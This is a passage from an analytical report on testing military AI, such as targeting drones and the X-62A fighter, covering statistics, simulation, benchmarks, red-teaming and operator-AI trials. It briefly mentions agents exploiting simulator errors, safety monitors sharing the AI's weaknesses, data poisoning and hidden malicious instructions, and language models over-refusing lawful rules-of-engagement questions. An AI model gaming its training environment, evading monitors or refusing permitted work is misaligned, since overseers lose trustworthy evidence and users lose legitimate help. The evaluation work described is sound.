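- The trials are independent, so a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.
- The system stays the same throughout, which Richard and colleagues warn may not hold for AI agents.
- The conditions occur in the test as often as they will in use. If all 299 flights take place over desert in June, the result does not apply to snow.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold in war, because an enemy who discovers a condition in which the drone fails will try to create it on every flight. The drone's average performance over ordinary conditions will then greatly overstate how well it will do.

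### When 1,000 images count as 39

Images from one flight share the same light and weather, and often the same vehicles. If the recogniser misses a launcher in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians express this resemblance as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if they are all identical. With *n* images in total and *m* from each flight, the effective sample size is:

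*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A tester might have 1,000 launcher images, 50 from each of 20 sorties. If the correlation between images from the same sortie (ρ) is 0.5, the effective sample is 1,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 39. The margin of error on a recall of 80% is then about 12.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 for 1,000 independent images.

Taking more images on the same sorties would hardly help, because 20 sorties with this correlation can never provide more information than 40 independent images. It would be better to fly more sorties, since 1,000 images from 40 sorties would provide as much information as about 77 independent images.

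If testers collected the 100 launcher sightings on 20 flights, five per flight, and ρ were again 0.5, the sightings would give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The risk of passing a recogniser with a true recall of only 80% would rise from 8% to roughly 20%. The drone's requirement should therefore specify the number of flights as well as the number of sightings.

### Why an average can hide a failing condition

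If 90 of the 100 launchers stand in easy conditions and the other ten stand under nets in snow at dusk, a recogniser that marks 84 of the 90 and 2 of the ten reaches the pass mark of 86, although it is nearly useless in the hard conditions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) recommends setting a separate performance requirement for each part of the assumed environment, because both the results and the needs may differ between conditions.

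Ten sightings are too few to assess launchers separately. A recogniser with a true recall of 80% would find all ten about 11% of the time, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate 80% recall with 90% confidence.

Testers could repeat the 100-launcher test for each combination of conditions. Two kinds of terrain, two of light and two of camouflage make eight combinations, so they would need 800 sightings. Good systems would also fail more often. A recogniser with 90% recall in every combination would pass any one of the eight tests about 93% of the time, but all eight only about 55% of the time.

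### Designed experiments

A designed experiment gets more information from each trial. Planners choose the factors that might affect performance, set a few levels for each, and vary them together in a balanced pattern. For the drone, they might vary terrain, light, camouflage and range at two levels each, which gives 16 combinations. They would then stage six sightings for each combination, or 96 in all.

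Every sighting then contributes to the estimate for every factor. To find the effect of snow, testers compare 48 sightings in snow with 48 in desert, and each group contains the same mix of light, nets and ranges. If they had changed one factor at a time from a single baseline, they would have had about 19 sightings in each of five settings and learned nothing about how the factors combine.

The results go into a statistical model. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of success, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the recall. A fitted model for the drone might be (with invented figures):

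log-odds = 3.0 − 0.5 (snow) − 0.5 (dusk) − 0.8 (nets) − 0.3 (each kilometre beyond the first) − 1.0 (snow and nets together)

In the easiest condition, the log-odds are 3.0 and recall is 95%. At 3 kilometres, in snow at dusk with nets, they are −0.4 and recall is 40%. The last term is an interaction: snow and nets together lower the log-odds by more than the sum of their separate effects. Without that term, the model would predict a recall of 65%.

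Designed experiments are well established in defence. DOT&E was teaching them to its staff by 2012, and its case studies include a logistic regression for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. Department of Defense guidance on autonomous systems notes that the department's regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, of which designed experiments are the best known.

The weak point in testing AI is the fitted model used to predict performance between the test points. Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot infer how a black-box system will perform in scenarios they have not tried. This seems slightly too strong, because average recall over many sightings may change steadily even if the results for single images are erratic. Testers can check by leaving flights at some distances, say 2,000 metres, out of the fit and comparing their results with the model's predictions.

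### Covering every pair of conditions

Ten factors at two levels each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If testers only want every pair of levels from different factors to occur together at least once, six runs are enough. Such a plan is called a covering array. In this one, 1 means that the condition is present.

| Run | Snow | Dusk | Long range | Decoys | Jamming | Moving launcher | Low camera angle | Haze | Nets | Traffic |
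|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each condition is present in three of the last five runs, and no two conditions share the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other, and both are absent in run 1. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, so an eleventh factor would need another run. Lanus and Freeman (2025) note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the number of runs grows only logarithmically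 with the number of factors.

The approach comes from software testing, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. The six runs would reliably expose a bug that crashed the drone's software whenever jamming coincided with long range. They could miss a fault that needed three conditions at once, because they include at most three-quarters of the possible three-condition combinations.

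A recogniser's faults are also partly random. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that trying each combination once may therefore be inadequate. Snow and nets occur together only in run 3. If they cut recall to 50%, a single launcher in that run would still have an even chance of being found, in which case the fault would go unnoticed. With 20 launchers, the fault would be clear, because a recogniser with 50% recall would find about ten and one with 90% recall would find about 18.

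Even then, testers would not know the cause, because run 3 also combines dusk, haze, long range and a low camera angle. They would have to fly more runs to separate the effects of these conditions. A covering array is therefore useful for finding problems in few runs, but a designed experiment is better for measuring them.

In its guidance on autonomous systems, the department favours testing more conditions over repeating the same ones. It argues that repetition reveals some of a system's variability but does not show how the system behaves across all the conditions it may meet, which could easily amount to billions or trillions of combinations. That is sound advice for spending a large budget, but the drone's testers still need enough repeats in each run to tell a fault from bad luck.

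### Measuring coverage

Testers can apply the same idea to data they already have by measuring combinatorial coverage, the share of all valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. With three two-level factors (terrain, light and nets), there are 12 possible pairs of levels. If the developer's images show only desert, by day and at dusk, each with and without nets, they contain eight of the 12 pairs, or 67% coverage.

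A second measure compares two datasets, such as one from training and one from the operating environment. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined it as:

pairs in the operating data but not in the training data ÷ all pairs in the operating data

If the operating data contain all 12 pairs, the result for the drone is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. All four missing pairs involve snow, so the team can also use the measure to decide what to film next. The AI manual suggests comparing datasets, and this is one way to do it.

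Cody and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts errors. They trained a model on upright handwritten digits and gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four features, such as its digit and darkness, and called it covered if every pair of its features occurred in the training data. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the model classified 96% of the 9,839 covered images and 81% of the 161 others correctly. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

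The measure did pick out the harder images, but at 45 degrees the model also failed on half of the covered ones, so high coverage is not evidence of good performance. The link between coverage and error also depended on the choice of features, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the one feature that was sensitive to rotation. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) likewise describes the usefulness of such measures as highly dependent on the dataset.

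Coverage measures usually record only whether a combination appears, not how often. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding data did not always correct the effect.

Coverage of full combinations of conditions, rather than pairs, tends to be very low. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) examined an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 76,416 valid combinations. An existing set of scenarios, which had not been designed for coverage, reached 2,001 of them (2.62%).

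### A defence example: finding aircraft in California

The clearest published defence application of these measures concerns software that finds aircraft in overhead images. SERC (2020), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, described a model that was trained on about 22,000 images of Southern California and performed significantly worse on about 10,000 images of Northern California. A model trained on the smaller northern set showed no drop in performance on the southern images.

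Coverage may explain why the larger training set had given the worse result. According to NRC slides from a workshop on AI in nuclear regulation, 12% of the feature pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern images, but only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. The model trained in the north had therefore been exposed to nearly all the feature pairs found in the south.

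Lanus and Freeman also report that researchers retrained the southern model with a small number of northern images. Images chosen to fill the gaps in coverage improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

A later experiment tested which conditions affect a model's performance. Researchers removed one combination of conditions at a time from a training set of satellite images of aircraft, trained a model from scratch each time, and tested it on a set that contained every combination. The type of landscape, the hour of day and the image resolution affected both precision and recall. The season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Given this result, testers could drop viewing angle from their test plan and use the flights to test other conditions.

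These results are good evidence that coverage can explain a failure and guide data collection, but weaker evidence that it can predict a failure, because the California comparison involved only two transfers between one pair of regions. The researchers also worked with stored images, not with a fielded system and its operators.

### Stopping early and reusing evidence

Testers can save trials by checking results as they arrive. In the drone's test, 15 missed launchers put the required 86 out of reach, so the team can stop there. A recogniser with 60% recall would usually miss its fifteenth launcher after about 38 sightings.

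A sequential test keeps a running score and stops when the score reaches a pass or fail limit. In the classic version, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald during the Second World War, each result adds the logarithm of its probability for a good system divided by its probability for a bad one. If good means 90% recall and bad means 80%, each launcher found adds 0.12 and each one missed subtracts 0.69. To match the risks of the 100-launcher test, the drone passes if its score reaches about 2.45 and fails if it falls to about −2.58. The test would end after roughly 60 launchers on average.

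Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose they plan to pass a drone after 299 trials without a failure, but when they see one failure they extend the test to 473 trials and pass the drone if it doesn't fail again. Their risk of passing a drone that is only 99% reliable rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

Bayesian methods start from earlier evidence and update it with each new result. Suppose the armed drone completed 200 developmental trials without a failure. If those trials were as realistic as the operational ones, and the testers began with no other opinion about the drone's reliability, they would need only 98 more trials without a failure to be 95% sure that its reliability exceeds 99%. If they gave each earlier trial half weight, they would need 198 more.

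The AI manual tells test organisations to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' results and simulations. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* that their team developed Bayesian methods for DOT&E that combine these sources with live-fire and operational tests. It is difficult to decide how much weight each source should get. For example, a contractor will want 200 easy flights over desert to count fully, but they should count for almost nothing when judging how the system performs in snow. The tester should set the weights before seeing the operational results and report how the conclusion changes with other weights.

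Stopping a test early with Bayesian methods can also increase the risk of a mistake. In one example in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), the method could have ended the test at the fourteenth group of results, but with a 22% conditional probability of a false positive. A programme that has promised 90% confidence in the conventional sense would need to check that its Bayesian stopping rule meets that standard.

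### Many cheap trials and a few realistic ones

Multi-fidelity testing combines cheap, simplified trials with expensive, realistic ones. The department's guidance recommends starting with large batches of simulated trials on single components. These show where the AI always succeeds and where it always fails. Testers then use live flights to test the conditions in between, where each result is most informative. If the live results differ from the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again.

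The number of live flights saved depends on how well simulated results predict live ones. Testers can simulate every live flight and thousands of others, then use the simulated results to correct for live conditions that happened to be easier or harder than average. If *r* is the correlation between simulated and live results, this correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *r*². At a correlation of 0.8, 100 live flights give an estimate as precise as about 280 would without simulation, but at 0.3 the equivalent is only about 110. Testers therefore need live data to determine whether a simulator is good enough.

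Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, worked through an example much like the reconnaissance drone. They tested software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, and varied the fidelity by blurring the video and by using two drones, one with a better camera. A map of the errors showed that most occurred near the edges of the picture, a pattern that cheap trials can reveal before testing on a range. The work is a demonstration of the approach, and they conclude that defence testers still need computational methods to merge such evidence into one estimate. Department of Defense (2025) guidance on simulation describes ways to combine the two kinds of data.

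### Can trials rule out rare catastrophes?

The main objection to all this is that the worst failures may be too rare for any affordable test to find, as the zero-failure rule illustrates.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
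| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 820 years |

After 299 trials of the armed drone without a failure, testers can claim only that it fails in fewer than 1 attack in 100. A force that made 1,000 attacks might still commit nearly ten unlawful ones. No statistical method in this section removes that limit, because each reduces the number of trials needed by assuming something about conditions the testers have not tried.

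Armies have never test-fired a missile 30,000 times either, but engineers can use physics to predict how a missile will perform in conditions they have not tested, which they cannot do for a learned model.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by looking for rare failures in the conditions that make them likely. Suppose the drone mistakes a bus for a launcher half the time in low sun and dust, and meets a bus in those conditions on one flight in 1,000. Testers flying ordinary missions would need about 6,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. If they staged the scene, five flights would probably be enough. They could then multiply the two rates to estimate that the mistake happens once in 2,000 flights. Researchers on self-driving cars automate this kind of search, as in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). The method works very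 well for dangers that a person or a search program looks for, but it doesn't estimate how often other dangers occur.

Runtime assurance can also reduce the number of trials needed. A simpler program monitors the AI and takes over if it is about to break a limit. If the AI tries to leave its permitted area on 1 flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, the drone will leave the area on 1 flight in 10,000. Testers can check the AI and the monitor with 299 failure-free trials each, about 600 in all, instead of 29,956 for the AI alone, though their confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90%. The department accepts weaker evidence about the AI when a validated monitor is on board.

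This is the best reply for limits that a simple program can check, such as position, speed and time. However, the staged attempts must resemble real ones, and the monitor must not share the AI's weaknesses. If false satellite-navigation signals mislead both, the monitor will fail at the same time as the AI. A simple monitor also cannot tell a fuel tanker from a launcher, since that is the problem the AI was built to solve. Department of Defense guidance recommends mathematical proof as a complement to physical tests, but proof has the same difficulty, because nobody can write an exact definition of what a launcher looks like on video.

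Supervised use is the most promising source of large numbers of trials for recognition errors. Porter and colleagues suggest that a system fielded for low-risk tasks should also record what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. A hundred unarmed drones, each flying once a day, would complete 30,000 flights in 300 days and log every vehicle they would have attacked. People would have to establish what each vehicle really was, and the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for most of a year.

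## How far can benchmarks, simulation and attack testing stand in for field trials?

Few programmes can leave a model unchanged for most of a year. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told the Pentagon's AI office to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that security authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months.

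Benchmarks, simulation and attack tests are often much quicker than field trials, but each supports a narrower conclusion.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or images with known answers, which testers can use to compare many models in a day. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *ARMOR 2025* to test language models on the rules that bind US forces. Its 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, are based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. They tested 21 models and list average scores for 20, from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The order of the top nine means little because their scores are within 1.5 points of each other, or about eight questions.

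In the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused to answer some lawful questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Those running a programme would want to know about this fault early.

The high scores are less reassuring than they look. In one question, an attack on a valuable target will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must pick the main legal constraint. The correct option restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive. The two wrong options are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model could answer correctly by rejecting these two extremes. A commander would need to know whether 15 deaths are excessive for this target, which the question does not test.

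Language models also drafted the questions, and a model may find its own questions easier. Johns and colleagues divided the drafting equally among Claude, GPT and Gemini models and had people check every question against its source. The checks should catch wrong answers but may not remove stylistic hints that a related model would pick up.

Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data included test material. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can answer 70% of the others, it scores 79%, and nobody can tell from the score how much comes from memorisation.

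In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026), from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, guarded against this by keeping 1,200 passages of US military doctrine and official defence news out of all the data on which they trained their model, Salute-LLM. Software turned the passages into 8,163 questions with written answers, and also into multiple-choice versions. GPT-5 then filtered out the weak questions, leaving 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice ones. Park and colleagues report that Salute-LLM, built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, performed strongly on defence questions and stayed competitive on general ones.

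The precautions cover only the training that the team controlled. The passages are public, so Qwen's developers may have included them in the original training data. Salute-LLM was also trained on questions that the same software generated from similar documents, so its test resembled its training, as would a test of the drone's recogniser on more of the developer's summer desert images. The result is fair evidence that the extra training helped with this kind of question, but much weaker evidence that the model would help a headquarters.

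Benchmarks are best for rejecting poor candidates and checking that a new version is no worse than the last. They rarely predict how a mission will turn out, because they omit the rest of the system. For example, a recogniser that scores five points higher on stored images but takes 14 seconds to process each one is too slow to get a bounding box to the drone's analyst within the required 10 seconds.

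### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Simulation can include more of the system. Defence testers distinguish three kinds of component, which they often mix in one test:

- Live components are real people using real equipment, such as an analyst watching video from a drone over real trucks.
- In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. The analyst might watch video from a simulated drone.
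- In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too, so a computer can run thousands of missions overnight.

A mixed test could fly a real drone under simulated jamming. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises programmes to start with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live components as the system matures. It also wants the government to own the simulators, so that they are independent of the developer, and to run the system's actual software in them where practical.

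Testers can use simulation to choose which conditions to test in flight. Simulation can also provide evidence of performance, but testers first have to validate the simulator against live data. For example, they might film 100 launchers and then recreate each sighting in the simulator.

| Launchers marked | Live flights | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Snow | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
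| Total | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The totals match exactly, but the simulator does not reproduce the effect of snow, so testers should compare results condition by condition. They should also check its predictions against new flights, because a team can keep adjusting a simulator until it reproduces old ones. If it predicts 75% recall in haze and the next 20 live sightings in haze produce only nine boxes, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a result that poor would occur less than 1% of the time if the prediction were right.

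Simulation results are most often misleading where the simulator's designers left something out. The department calls this the "reality gap" and attributes it to unmodelled uncertainties and interactions. Speeding up a simulation can also make its results unrealistic, because some AI software works properly only in real time. A simulator that pauses until the recogniser has finished each frame would hide a delay long enough to ruin a real mission.

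An AI agent that learns in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and testing it in the same simulator would then give it credit for doing so. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that more of an agent's learning transfers to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. Testers have to use flight tests to find out how much transfers.

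The Pentagon is nevertheless investing in AI-enabled simulation through Ender's Foundry, one of the seven priority projects in Hegseth's memorandum. But in its own guidebook, the department treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

### The X-62A fighter tests

The best-known attempt to move from simulation to live flight involves the X-62A, an F-16 that AI software can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. The effort began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how teams entered AI agents in one-on-one dogfights in a detailed simulation of the F-16.

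In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the teams first ran the software in a simulation, then connected real hardware to the simulation, and only then flew.

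By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, including the first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, and later the two jets flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's safety trip system let a team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

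*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials would not disclose how often the AI won. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents".

The flights support that claim well, but they are weak evidence of any one agent's reliability. Even if a single agent had flown all 21 without a takeover, testers could be 95% confident only that pilots would need to take over on fewer than 13% of flights. In fact, the pilots switched between several agents and the software changed by an average of about 4,800 lines per flight, so there was no fixed system whose reliability could be measured.

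The conditions were also limited. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors integrated, flew in uncontested airspace and faced only cooperative opponents. The department's guidebook treats the aircraft as a surrogate, on which developers can test software before installing it in combat aircraft. Good results on the X-62A would not establish how the same agent would handle a lighter, uncrewed jet.

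Later tests have filled some of these gaps. In May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The flight drew a lot of attention but probably added little evidence.

The April 2026 tests matter more because the agents used a real sensor. They took live data from an infrared pod and intercepted airborne targets 27 times on eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Intercepts from the same flight are not independent, so these amount to fewer than 27 independent trials, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

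*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme in which the test team installed a third-party developer's agent and tried stricter rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The aircraft is due to receive a radar next. The Air Force has also begun to convert ordinary F-16s. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in July that the first had flown, with a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control.

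### Testing with unfamiliar input

Simulators and benchmarks mostly contain conditions that somebody expected. Testers find out how a model performs under distribution shift by testing it on data that differs from its training data.

The cheapest method is to degrade images. Testers copy their test set, add blur, noise or haze in steps, and run the recogniser on each version. Recall might fall from 90% to 88%, 84% and then 71%, which would put the recogniser below its 80% threshold at the last step. Testers then need real footage from a dusty or shaking camera to find out which version resembles field conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that many models are brittle and fail in counterintuitive ways when sensor data are noisy or incomplete. Testers should therefore try combinations, such as slight blur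 with a few lost frames, even if the recogniser handles each problem separately.

To test a system on new terrain, testers withhold a whole region from the training data. Withholding random images is not enough, because the training set may still contain other images of the same hillside. Performance can vary by region, as it did for the aircraft detector that did worse in Northern California than in Southern California.

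To test how a recogniser handles unseen vehicles, testers withhold a whole vehicle type from the training data. If the type is a civilian lorry, the recogniser should leave it unmarked. If it is a new launcher, the recogniser may well miss it, but the system should ideally warn the analyst about an unfamiliar object.

Many systems calculate a score for how unfamiliar an image is. Testers can measure the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A result of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the score separates the two groups completely.

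Even a good result can mislead, because unfamiliar images are not always the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose testers show the recogniser 200 images of unseen vehicles:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser right | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Recogniser wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The system warned about 160 of the 200 images, or 80%. The 30 errors that came without a warning matter most for the mission, since the analyst had no reason to doubt them.

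### Testing without knowing the right answer

All these tests need someone to label the images. A drone can film far more vehicles than people can identify, and for a tactical plan there may be no agreed right answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem and have three partial solutions to it.

In differential testing, testers give the same input to two versions of a system and look for disagreements. For example, they could run a recogniser and its compressed version on 100,000 unlabelled frames. If the two disagree on 600, people need to check only those 600 to find out which version was wrong. The method works well for checking compression or an update, but it cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. Two models with the same training data will probably share many mistakes.

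Metamorphic testing relies on knowing how the output should change when the input changes. If testers flip a frame from left to right, the box a recogniser draws around a vehicle should move to the mirrored position. If they brighten the frame slightly, the box should stay where it is. A fighter agent should turn left in the mirror image of a situation where it turned right. For a language model, testers can shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question and check that it still picks the same answer. A violation shows that something is wrong even when nobody knows what the vehicle was. But passing proves only consistency, since a recogniser that never marked anything would pass both image tests.

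Fuzz testing means feeding a system huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes, freezes or broken safety rules. For the drone, the inputs might be video packets with missing parts or frames with impossible timestamps. Testers only need to know what must never happen, not the right output for each input. Fuzzing is good at finding faults in the conventional software around the model, but much less useful for testing whether the recogniser confuses tankers with launchers, since random noise looks like neither.

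### Testing against an enemy

Random inputs are a poor substitute for inputs an opponent has chosen carefully. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the team's measurements should depend on the kind of attack.

- For poisoned data, the team adds tampered items to a copy of the training data. It measures how many the developer's checks catch, and how the resulting model behaves. The National Academies warn that a model retrained on corrupted data could get much worse without anyone noticing.
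- For deceptive inputs, it compares recall and false alarms with and without the deception, in otherwise identical conditions. Without that comparison, testers might blame a decoy for an error that poor light caused.
- For model extraction, it measures how much an outsider could learn from using the system or from a captured drone, and whether anyone would notice the attempt.

The US defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 gave the defence department 180 days to write a security policy for AI. According to Courtney, the policy must cover threats including tampering, model extraction, malicious instructions hidden in a language model's input, and attacks through suppliers. Courtney also finds that there is still no joint standard for adversarial testing, so each service decides which tests a system needs. One service might therefore accept a recogniser after tests that another would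 consider too easy.

Defence organisations seldom publish detailed results of these tests, partly because a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. Outsiders can therefore judge the methods better than the results.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. If the recogniser handles 100 random sightings correctly, testers might conclude that it would handle 97% of future ones. They cannot draw the same conclusion from 100 known deceptions, because these are not a random sample of what the enemy will do. An enemy who learns that the developer has trained the model to see through three types of net will look for a fourth. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that a test team's assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats.

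Testers can get a more useful result by letting the attacking team study the defences and invent new attacks, then reporting how long the team took to find one that worked. A commander learns more from "a skilled team with access to the model needed three weeks" than from "the model resisted all 100 attacks". This approach fits the suggestion by Porter and colleagues to compare the speed of attackers and developers. The time is only an estimate of how long an enemy would need, since the enemy may have more people or better ideas.

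### What only field trials have shown

Field trials have shown how an AI model behaves once it becomes part of a larger system. The National Academies cite Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video, as evidence that testing a model alone is already hard. They add that building the model into a military system creates "formidable new complexities".

The X-62A is the clearest example. Simulated dogfights could suggest that an agent would fly well, but only live flights could show that it could control a real jet close to another aircraft. Live flights were also the only way to show that infrared data from a real sensor were good enough to guide an intercept. An Air Force official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying the agents was critical for checking how live flight differs from the simulator.

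Field trials can miss weaknesses too. The X-62A's opponents cooperated with the test, so the dogfights revealed little about how an agent would cope with a pilot trying to exploit its habits. The Department of Defense also expects some vulnerabilities to emerge only in real use.

The Army could test the drone in conditions closer to war by giving an opposing unit several launchers, a week to hide them and no script. If the testers recorded the simulator's prediction beforehand, the trial would also show how far to trust the simulator next time.

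## How are the operator and the AI tested together?

The analyst decides what the unit reports, so a trial of the drone has to test the analyst as well as the recogniser. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) propose treating the human as a component of the system, an idea they presented at the Seoul summit on military AI. They argue that users raise or lower the performance of nearly every AI-enabled system, so a score for the algorithm alone does not predict results in the field. The Department of Defense's AI manual calls for a strategy for evaluating operators and AI together, but leaves the test design to the programme.

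### Why a better model can make a worse team

Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 95% reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct. It may do worse in practice than an AI that is 90% reliable and easier to work with. Here is how that could happen over 1,000 decisions, with invented figures:

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on its own | 950 | 900 |
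| Errors the analyst corrects | 10 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Right answers the analyst overrules | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers from the team | 950 | 960 |

Analysts may miss A's errors because they stop looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed bad advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

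Testers look for four problems in particular:

- Over-reliance means following the AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, as Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) define it in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Researchers call the tendency automation bias. An analyst may approve a false box, or overlook a launcher because no box appeared.
- Under-use means ignoring or overruling good advice. Researchers call the tendency algorithm aversion.
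- Excessive workload means that the task demands more attention and effort than the operator can give. A recogniser can add to the workload if its false alarms take time to dismiss.
- Poor understanding means that the operator cannot predict what the system will do. For instance, the analyst may not know that the recogniser often misses launchers under nets in snow.

### A test for the drone

Testers need results from analysts alone, from the recogniser alone, and from analysts using the recogniser. Without the recogniser-only results, they cannot tell whether the analysts improve on its performance.

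Suppose the testers have film of 200 vehicles. Half are launchers, and the rest are decoys, tankers and other vehicles that the recogniser often mistakes for launchers. Ten analysts from an ordinary unit each judge 20 vehicles alone and a different 20 with the recogniser. Nobody sees the same vehicle twice, and every vehicle gets one judgement of each kind. Half the analysts start with the recogniser and half without it, so that practice does not favour either condition. They have 20 seconds per vehicle, as in the drone's requirement. The results might be:

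| | Launchers reported, of 100 | Other vehicles reported, of 100 | Right answers, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 70 | 10 | 160 (80%) |
| Recogniser alone | 88 | 12 | 176 (88%) |
| Analysts with the recogniser | 82 | 14 | 168 (84%) |

The recogniser helps the analysts, but the team does worse than the recogniser alone. The recogniser was wrong about 24 vehicles, and the analysts accepted 18 of those errors (75%) and corrected the other six. It was right about 176 vehicles, but the analysts overruled it on 14 of them (8%).

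If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong advice that people accept and *r* the share of right advice that they reject, then for a yes-or-no decision:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to fix and more right answers that they could overrule by mistake. If a recogniser is right 97% of the time and analysts fix half its errors, they raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. They lose that gain if they also overrule slightly more than 1.5% of its right answers.

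The test also checks the assumptions behind the drone's requirement. Analysts confirmed 79 of the 88 launchers that the recogniser marked, which matches the assumed 90%. But they also approved nine of its 12 false boxes. The estimate of one false report every 17 hours assumed that they would approve only one in 200. The vehicles in this test were unusually easy to mistake for launchers, but the estimate clearly needs to be rechecked.

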